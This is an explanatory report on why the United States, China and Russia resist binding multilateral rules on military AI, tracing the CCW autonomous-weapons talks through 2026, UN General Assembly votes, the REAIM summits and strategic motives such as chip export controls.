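# Great-power competition over AI and why states resist multilateral rules on its security uses

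## What counts as security-relevant AI and what multilateral rules are

Security-relevant AI is artificial intelligence that is used, or that a government could readily adapt, for military, intelligence or cyber purposes. It includes both the targeting software of a single drone and the most capable general-purpose commercial models. The great powers are states with the military and economic weight to shape the international order, here chiefly the United States, China and Russia. They treat this technology as a source of advantage over one another and have kept most of its military and intelligence uses out of binding international rules.

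States have discussed autonomous weapons, one part of the field, since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty. Military AI as a whole reached the UN General Assembly only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Before that, governments discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN. In all these talks, people use the same words for quite different machines and kinds of commitment.

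### Four kinds of system

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy's truck-mounted air-defence radar somewhere in a valley with two villages. It can use AI in this operation in four ways, and the human has a different role in each.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the valley, an officer launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, and sets its search area and flying time. Its sensors compare their readings with a stored target profile, such as the radar's emissions and the outline of the truck, and a match triggers the strike. The officer chose the type of target and the limits of the search, but not that particular truck. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that states have charged with promoting the law of war. Its central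 concern, set out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), is that the user cannot know in advance what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

A weapon can meet the definition without using AI. Landmines meet it, as the ICRC points out, and so do some guns that warships use against incoming missiles. The Israeli Harpy drone, which hunted radars from the early 1990s, arguably met it too, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

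The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is close to the ICRC's: both describe a weapon that selects and engages targets after activation. However, the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research arm, finds no agreed definition in international forums. One difficulty is that the same machine can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is set up and used. The Pentagon separates fully autonomous weapons from "operator-supervised" ones, which a human watches and can stop, and from "semi-autonomous" ones, which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Specialists often call the supervising human "on the loop" and the selecting human "in the loop". The American company Anduril's Altius drones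 can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still approved each engagement. Just Security therefore classes the Altius as potentially autonomous but semi-autonomous in practice. New orders or a software update could remove the operator's approval step.

An AI decision-support system proposes targets or courses of action to a human who formally decides. In the valley example, the software combines satellite images, sensor data and mobile-phone signals, marks one truck as the probable radar and recommends a missile. An officer reads the recommendation and approves it. This officer chooses a particular truck at a particular moment, which is, at least formally, more control than the officer with the loitering munition had. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns of "automation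 bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. Under pressure, the officer can end up approving recommendations without properly checking them. The ICRC does not want armies to give these tools up, since they can also show where civilians are and help to spare them.

But its definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision support. A treaty using that definition would not cover targeting software as long as a person approved each target, no matter how many the software proposed a day. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, more broadly treats the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

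AI in nuclear command is software used in the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. If a strike destroys a nuclear power's radar, that country's early-warning software may register the loss, classify the strike as the start of a larger attack and pass that assessment up the chain of command. A human leader still decides whether to launch, but has little time and relies on information that software helped to assemble. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says AI decision-support tools must never be used in nuclear command and control. The UN General Assembly has made the milder request that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including those that contain AI.

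Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the valley, an analyst might use one to translate and summarise intercepted messages, while a cyber unit uses the same model to find a flaw in the radar's network and switch the radar off. The humans set the goal, but if the model works as an agent, they may see few of the steps it takes. The ICRC notes that AI tools can already find and exploit new software vulnerabilities, or conduct harmful cyber operations autonomously. Because nobody in this version of the story has fired a weapon, a treaty about weapons may not cover the operation.

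### Dual use and the security dilemma

A technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. Missiles are a fairly easy case, despite their similarity to civilian space rockets, because they have a measurable range and payload. The states in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement, sort missiles largely by whether they can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent measures, and the same trained model can draft a contract or search a power grid's software for weaknesses, depending on the request. The closest measure is compute, the processing power used to train the model, which roughly indicates how capable it is but not how people use it.

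The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) describes an AI model that scientists use to discover drugs. In six hours, it suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons, including highly toxic nerve agents. These were only designs, and making a nerve agent is a separate task. Still, the model could be used to design weapons without anyone rebuilding it.

GPS began as a defence project and spread to civilians, but most of the interesting advances in AI come from companies. Their engineers do not design with military uses in mind, and armed forces then adapt the results. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

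Dual use worsens an older problem, which the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. One state's defensive preparations make another less safe and prompt it to arm in turn, even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. Software that finds radar trucks closely fits this description. Its owner may want early warning of an invasion, but the neighbour sees a tool that could locate its air defences and mobile missile launchers on the first day of a war, and automates its own forces so that they react faster. The ICRC warns that such speed raises the risk of miscalculation and escalation, which leaves both countries worse off than before.

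### What the law of war already requires

Existing law applies to all of these systems. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, whether or not a treaty mentions it. In 2019, the CCW's member states reaffirmed that this law covers autonomous weapons.

The central duty in international humanitarian law is distinction, which means that parties to a conflict may attack combatants and military objectives but never civilians or civilian objects. An object counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A military radar generally qualifies by its nature, while a hotel that houses troops for a night qualifies only because of its use and may lose that status once they leave.

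Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A radar may be a lawful target in an empty field but an unlawful one beside a full school. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the facts have changed.

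The law of war bans any weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires, regardless of how it is used. To identify such weapons early, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to review the legality of each new weapon. The United States never ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy.

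How much this demands of AI is disputed. The ICRC reasons that only humans can make these legal judgements, so the officer who activates an autonomous weapon must be able to answer for every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and period of its use. It concludes that using such weapons against people is difficult, if not impossible, to reconcile with the law. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one preparing to fire may look much the same to a sensor. The ICRC has itself called for a new treaty since 2021, and it concedes that states differ on which limits follow from the existing rules. A government can oppose a treaty because it considers present law strict enough.

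### The ladder of commitments

Beyond the existing law, states can bind themselves more or less tightly.

| Commitment | What it obliges a state to do | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | Its own forces must follow the policy until the government changes it | No other state |
| Bilateral understanding | Keep a promise to one other government, with legal force only if the two make it a treaty | Either of the two |
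| Political declaration | Nothing in law; endorsing states put their reputation behind shared principles | No outsider, though any state can stay away |
| General Assembly resolution | As a rule, nothing in law | No single state; opponents need enough votes |
| Binding instrument (a treaty or protocol) | Carry out legal duties, if it joins | Any one participant where the talks run by consensus; elsewhere a state can only refuse to join |

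The best-known unilateral policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Under it, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level varies with the situation. Britain uses a different standard, "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A government can change a unilateral policy without other states' agreement. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS.

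A legislature can make such a policy harder to change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that would impose a framework of human judgement and responsibility on the US military, while largely endorsing the military's adoption of autonomous weapons. Even if Congress passed the bill, it would not give foreign governments the right to complain of a breach.

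Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a bilateral understanding in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2023, the United States had launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and opened it to endorsement by any government.

### Votes and vetoes

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto, unlike in the Security Council. Important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, other questions need a simple majority, and abstentions do not count. The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), by 118 votes to 9, or 93 per cent of the votes cast, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. *Global Governance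 of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained. The Assembly "demanded" human control over nuclear command, but those states remain legally free to ignore the resolution.

The CCW is a framework convention, a general treaty with five protocols on particular weapons such as blinding lasers, and a new protocol on autonomous weapons could be added. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Any deal is therefore likely to be weak enough for every party to accept, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At the Geneva conference of November 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and the parties settled for "elaborate", as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*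 (2026), written for a group that campaigns for a treaty. But whatever does pass has at least the acquiescence of the great powers.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and the UN General Assembly also differ in what they can cover. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an advocacy group of scholars, fears that a CCW protocol would neglect human rights and might leave out nuclear weapons. It prefers a forum in the General Assembly, open to every state. A majority there can convene a conference to write a treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the treaty binds only the states that join.

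### Three kinds of refusal

Critics who complain that the great powers reject rules on military AI may mean that these states refuse all rules, refuse binding rules, or refuse a particular forum.

No great power openly refuses all rules. The CCW's 2019 statement that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons passed by consensus, with no objection from the United States, Russia or China. A government can refuse to be bound by any new treaty and still accept existing law, publish its own policy and even sign declarations.

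A state can reject a forum for making AI rules without rejecting all rules. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told a UN meeting that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The US delegation made a similar objection to a General Assembly resolution on military AI, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Because the US objection is to control by international bodies, it leaves room for the Pentagon's directive and for a bargain with Beijing.

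Treaty supporters also object to some forums, as ICRAC's doubts about the CCW show, so an objection to a venue does little by itself to show that a government opposes binding rules. How the government behaves in a forum it accepts is better evidence. A government that insists on the CCW and then blocks every mandate to negotiate there is refusing binding rules.

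## What states have accepted and refused since 2013

In September 2026, the United States, Russia, India, Israel and Britain each told a preparatory meeting in Geneva that the CCW is the right forum for discussing autonomous weapons. Russia added that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Their conduct in the CCW is therefore a fair test of whether they would accept binding rules at all. The statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic, unofficial transcript.

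### Ten years of discussion

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can take part, and the consensus rule applies there too.

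In one of the group's early rounds, Russia and the United States objected to naming human control as a critical issue, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that favours a treaty. Russia also objected to any mention that the work might lead to a "normative and operational framework", diplomats' phrase for rules of some kind.

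Many states wanted the review conference of December 2021 to move towards a ban. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. The parties instead told the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 they went a little further and asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so governments could accept the word whether or not they wanted a treaty.

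### A draft that most governments could accept

The experts spent 30 days of formal meetings on this task between 2024 and 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined these weapons much as the Pentagon and the ICRC do. The draft would prohibit some of these systems and regulate the others.

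Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 39 CCW parties, including France and Germany, signed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states calling for negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that the number had reached 76 by September. Seventy of these states were CCW parties, a majority of the convention's 128.

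On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated what he hoped was a final compromise. He had already cut a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered manufacturing among other things. Some delegations had rejected its use of "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken states' existing duties.

Most of the delegations that spoke could accept what remained of the text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records France, Canada and South Korea accepting it and Japan and Australia broadly supporting it. Britain was still studying the changes but thought the text reflected the balance of views in the room. Switzerland called it a minimum and warned against any further deletion. Russia said a number of points needed more work. The American delegate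 praised the overall approach but wanted to check that the passages on existing law stated it accurately, which he called a technical exercise.

The next evening the chair put on record that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. On this reading, a drone that can complete a whole mission alone would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if its operator normally approves each strike.

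The chair also clarified an exception for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". It covers a weapon that an officer sends against one particular radar battery, but not a weapon that selects which radars to hit after the officer enters "air-defence radars".

According to the United Nations transcript of that session, Türkiye then said it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, took "must" in the text to mean each state's existing duties. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and moved the delegates to another room.

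### What the September report lost

The United States and Russia secured the removal of several safeguards after organisers switched off the UN cameras and asked civil society observers to leave, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post investigation. The two delegations spent almost 15 hours revising the document on the last day. Each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had.

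They removed language requiring autonomous weapons to behave in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. This would have meant that the user of the loitering munition in the valley could foresee how it would behave over the villages, and that it would behave that way every time. They also removed a provision on ethical considerations and references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out why a weapon struck a school bus instead of a radar truck, and who was responsible.

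Another deleted provision would have required humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. It came closer than anything else in the draft to regulating the step at which militaries normally use decision-support software.

Human Rights Watch also notes that the report no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, and that it refers only to international humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The narrower wording leaves out human rights law, for example. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews of modified systems, and Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a human must authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Brazil complained that the text fell short of even existing law because it left out the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated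 or limited.

The evidence that the United States and Russia weakened the text is fairly strong, but it does not show which of them insisted on which deletion. No public record of the closed session exists. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. Human Rights Watch also names the two countries, but it campaigns for a treaty. However, the public statements fit this account. Russia and the United States had asked for more changes the day before, and Austria afterwards complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute. The American delegate told the preparatory meeting that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to review modified systems.

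The report still contains the definition, a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with that law, and measures to reduce bias and keep humans accountable. None of these provisions is binding. Germany called the result excellent given how far apart the governments had been, and the United States praised the definition and the passages on human judgement. The ICRC called the report a missed opportunity because it mostly restates general principles and gives no specific guidance to people who build or use these weapons.

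### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report left the next step to the review conference in November. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. They proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. Shortly before the conference, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the US and Russia looked set to resist such talks.

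The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Russia blocked the agenda, but a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. September's figure of 76 was based on a stricter test.

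Løvold followed the proposal through the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The text now had "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared, meant mainly to specify and codify existing law. Because the CCW is itself a framework convention, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.

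During the night the pro-treaty majority made one concession after another. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without that presumption. At about two in the morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

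The mandates that the parties have adopted since 2013 show how far the talks had moved.

| Year | Task the parties set |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The 2026 mandate uses the same verb as the 2021 mandate, but its object has changed from measures to elements and then to a whole instrument. The experts now have two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. The parties will then decide whether it should be binding, and any single party can still prevent it from being binding.

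Opinions on this outcome differ widely. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". A diplomat quoted in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, said the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol but that it "remains a possibility". Løvold considers the process non-committal and thinks states that want rules will have to look elsewhere. Løvold's reading is legally the safer one, because the new mandate doesn't oblige any state to accept anything, but this is the first time the group has had the task of drafting an instrument.

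### Who objected to what

Russia opposed new rules most strongly. In September it saw no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions or prohibitions, and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. In November its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to any negotiations.

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to Jurist, and Løvold describes American and Russian delegates working together to weaken the text during the week. But only Russia is reported to have objected in the final hours. The American delegation may not have needed to object by then, because the November decision was close to its September position. It had asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions and had spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument".

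India did not want a negotiating mandate either. It asked for time to "continue deliberations" and a place where governments could compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. It also warned against stigmatising new technology and against creating a parallel set of rules in another forum. Israel said little in September, except that it was ready to continue the discussion and that the report did not prejudge the nature of any outcome. In November Reuters named Israel, along with the United States and Russia, as an opponent of quick, legally binding rules.

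China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped the review conference would use "consensus-based negotiations" to reach a mandate that everyone could accept. Those negotiations would be over the mandate rather than a treaty, and China neither publicly endorsed nor rejected a binding protocol at the meeting.

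France and Germany joined the Irish-led call for negotiations in October. Britain, an opponent in 2021, did not, although it was content with the draft of 3 September. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations* lists all three among the states that resisted being bound, which is hard to reconcile with France and Germany joining the call. Neither, however, had made a treaty a condition. France told the September meeting that the next mandate "could be" one for negotiations and that it would work towards whatever could win consensus, while Germany spoke only of a "meaningful instrument". Both supported negotiations but were willing to settle for less, and did so.

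### Votes in the General Assembly

Governments can vote against a General Assembly resolution without blocking it, so their preferences are more visible there than in the CCW. The Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
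| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, and the 2024 resolution arranged informal consultations in New York. Neither required states to limit any weapon, but Russia still voted no every time. The United States voted yes twice, then no in 2025. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024, then voted no. India went from a no in 2023 to an abstention in 2024. China abstained in 2023 and has not voted against any of the three resolutions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a further vote, apparently in autumn 2026, with about as much support as before.

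The United States made the same reversal in votes on military AI as a whole. In 2024 it voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and 5 abstentions. In 2025 it voted against a similar text, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association. The 2025 text did little more than authorise a three-day meeting in 2026 for governments to exchange views and consider next steps.

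In 2023, the United States opposed a treaty but promoted voluntary principles of its own. By 2025, after a change of president, it also opposed a non-binding resolution.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the main attempt to agree on voluntary principles outside the UN. They cover military AI in general, including decision-support systems. The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its "call to action". The hosts had not invited Russia, and Israel attended but did not sign.

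A similar number of states, 61, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. The United States endorsed it, but China did not.

The third summit was due in September 2025 but took place in February 2026, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reported that only 35 of the 85 governments present in A Coruña, Spain, signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China did not.

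Other sources give 40 or 45 signatories, most likely because governments can endorse a voluntary declaration after the summit has closed. The figure of 35 comes from the event itself. On any of these counts, support fell by at least a quarter from Seoul. China had stopped endorsing the declarations after the first summit and the United States after the second, so by 2026 neither of the two leading AI powers supported the newest text.

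### The exemptions in civilian AI law

Governments have meanwhile agreed on much law and policy for civilian AI, but they have excluded military uses from it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed binding law on AI. Article 2 exempts systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. Because of the word "exclusively", the act still covers dual-use systems, such as one that a company sells to both hospitals and armies, but not targeting software that an army commissions for itself.

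The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the treaty. It also lets each party decide whether to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, including intelligence work, though those activities must still respect international law.

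In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and likewise limited both to the "non-military domain". The panel assesses evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does, and the dialogue brings governments together to discuss policy. Under this limit, a panel report on the risks of advanced models would have to leave out how armed forces use them.

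States dispute the UN's role even in civilian AI. On 25 November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's part in discussions of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

### The uses that no new agreement covers

Autonomous weapons are the only security-relevant use of AI for which states have a mandate to draft an international instrument. Armies already use decision-support systems on a large scale, but governments have addressed them only in the REAIM texts, other voluntary declarations and exchanges of views in New York. Much the same is true of frontier models used in intelligence and cyber operations, and the main civilian agreements exclude these uses or let governments exclude them. The General Assembly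 has adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The law of war still governs the use of all these systems in armed conflict, but peacetime espionage largely falls outside it.

Which states refuse a text depends on how much it would require of them. Russia has opposed new legal duties, the negotiations that might lead to them, and most non-binding resolutions. The United States has opposed binding rules throughout but accepted voluntary ones until 2025. China tends not to refuse outright, but it has avoided committing itself since the 2023 summit in The Hague. India and Israel prefer open-ended discussion to negotiation.

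France and Germany supported negotiations on autonomous weapons, but they also belong to the EU and the Council of Europe, whose members kept defence out of both organisations' AI laws. This makes it hard to blame only the three great powers for resistance to multilateral rules. A government can want a treaty on one class of weapon and still not want an outside body to examine how its armed forces and intelligence services use AI.

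## Why powerful states treat advanced AI as a strategic advantage

Governments that shield their military and intelligence uses of AI from outside scrutiny expect the technology to give them power over their rivals, and fear that their rivals could gain the same advantage. They see several ways this could happen, some of which have been tested in war while others are still forecasts.

### Six routes from AI to power

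The most familiar military advantage of AI is faster targeting. To destroy a radar truck, an army has to detect it, identify it, fix its position, choose a weapon, get approval and strike. If those steps take two hours and the crew drives away after forty minutes, the missile hits an empty field. Decision-support software can remove much of the delay and let the same staff handle many more targets in a day. Commanders hope to plan faster too, because an enemy who decides more slowly keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed.

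Autonomy could also make large numbers of cheap drones more useful. A small attack drone can cost a few hundred dollars, often far less than the vehicle it destroys. But each one normally needs a trained pilot and a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Onboard software can steer the drone over the last stretch to its target after the link fails. If one person could also direct a group of drones, the supply of pilots would no longer limit the size of an attack.

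In cyber operations, a frontier model can read a program's code, find a flaw and write software to exploit it. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaw first. The side with the better model, or with enough compute to run many copies, therefore has an advantage in both attack and defence, at least until the other side catches up.

Intelligence agencies collect far more messages, images and recordings than their analysts can examine. AI can translate and sort this material and find connections, such as the same vehicle appearing near several missile sites. Some results help commanders choose targets, while others help political leaders judge what a rival intends, which may be more valuable than any single strike.

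Economic growth from AI would add to a state's power more slowly. If AI raised a country's growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, its economy would be about a fifth larger after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. The country could then spend about a fifth more on its armed forces without raising their share of the economy.

AI could also speed up AI research. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a country that leads today could pull further ahead and improve its targeting software, drones and cyber tools as it does. People who speak of a decisive advantage in AI often mean one gained this way.

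### What the governments have written

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued its current AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the US military to become an "AI-first" force, calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", and says that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend, so Hegseth is accepting some unreliability in return for speed.

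Several of the strategy's seven leading projects follow the routes above. Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI, and Agent Network applies AI agents to everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in "hours not years". Hegseth wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law, and exercises that make no real use of AI will have their funding reviewed.

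The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Trump justifies moving quickly by writing that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. He wants agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or substantially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Intelligence agencies must collect more information about foreign AI and help American companies resist "distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

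The memorandum also requires reliable, controllable systems and keeps commanders accountable for lawful use, so Trump is not asking for speed alone. But the US government would set and check these standards itself. The public texts of the strategy and the memorandum contain no proposals for limits shared with rivals.

Chinese military doctrine describes a coming shift to "intelligentised" warfare. In the previous stage, which Chinese officers call "informationised", networks and sensors give commanders better information. In the new stage, AI helps commanders decide and uncrewed systems do more of the fighting. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that the armed forces should develop uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities faster. China has not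 fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have to work out this doctrine largely from exercises and other countries' wars.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of moving technology, people and data between civilian organisations and the armed forces. This policy matters a great deal for AI because companies lead its development. In a 2017 national strategy, China also set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Dossier*, call that strategy more aspirational than prescriptive, but American policymakers saw it as a direct challenge.

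The best-known Russian statement is also from 2017, when Vladimir Putin told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. Russia has no frontier AI company comparable to the American or Chinese ones, and its military AI work has concentrated on battlefield uses. In June 2025 Putin announced that Russia was forming a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems.

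Trade restrictions are more convincing evidence than strategy papers or speeches that a government sees advanced AI as a strategic advantage, because the government gives up sales and angers its own companies by imposing them. The people who write strategy papers and speeches can exaggerate, since they often want bigger budgets or a more fearsome reputation.

### Export controls on chips and models

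The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and the Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. US officials spoke of "throwing sand in the gears". As Triolo and colleagues describe the reasoning, a company needs very advanced chips to train a frontier model, and few firms can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of the world's supply. On this reasoning, Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips will struggle to build such models and will have less to pass on to the Chinese military.

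The controls also gave China a strong reason to make its own chips, and it sped up its efforts to do so. Presidents Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they have disagreed about how to handle this. Biden mainly tried to deny technology to China, while Trump has been more willing to sell it. Biden's "AI diffusion" rule would have extended export controls to the weights of advanced models, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough compute run it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which were more powerful than those the rules had allowed, to approved customers in China.

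Trump's reluctance to restrict AI makes the events of June 2026 more surprising. In the preceding weeks, he delayed an executive order that would have set up voluntary reporting of advanced AI releases, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He then issued a slimmer order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

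On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

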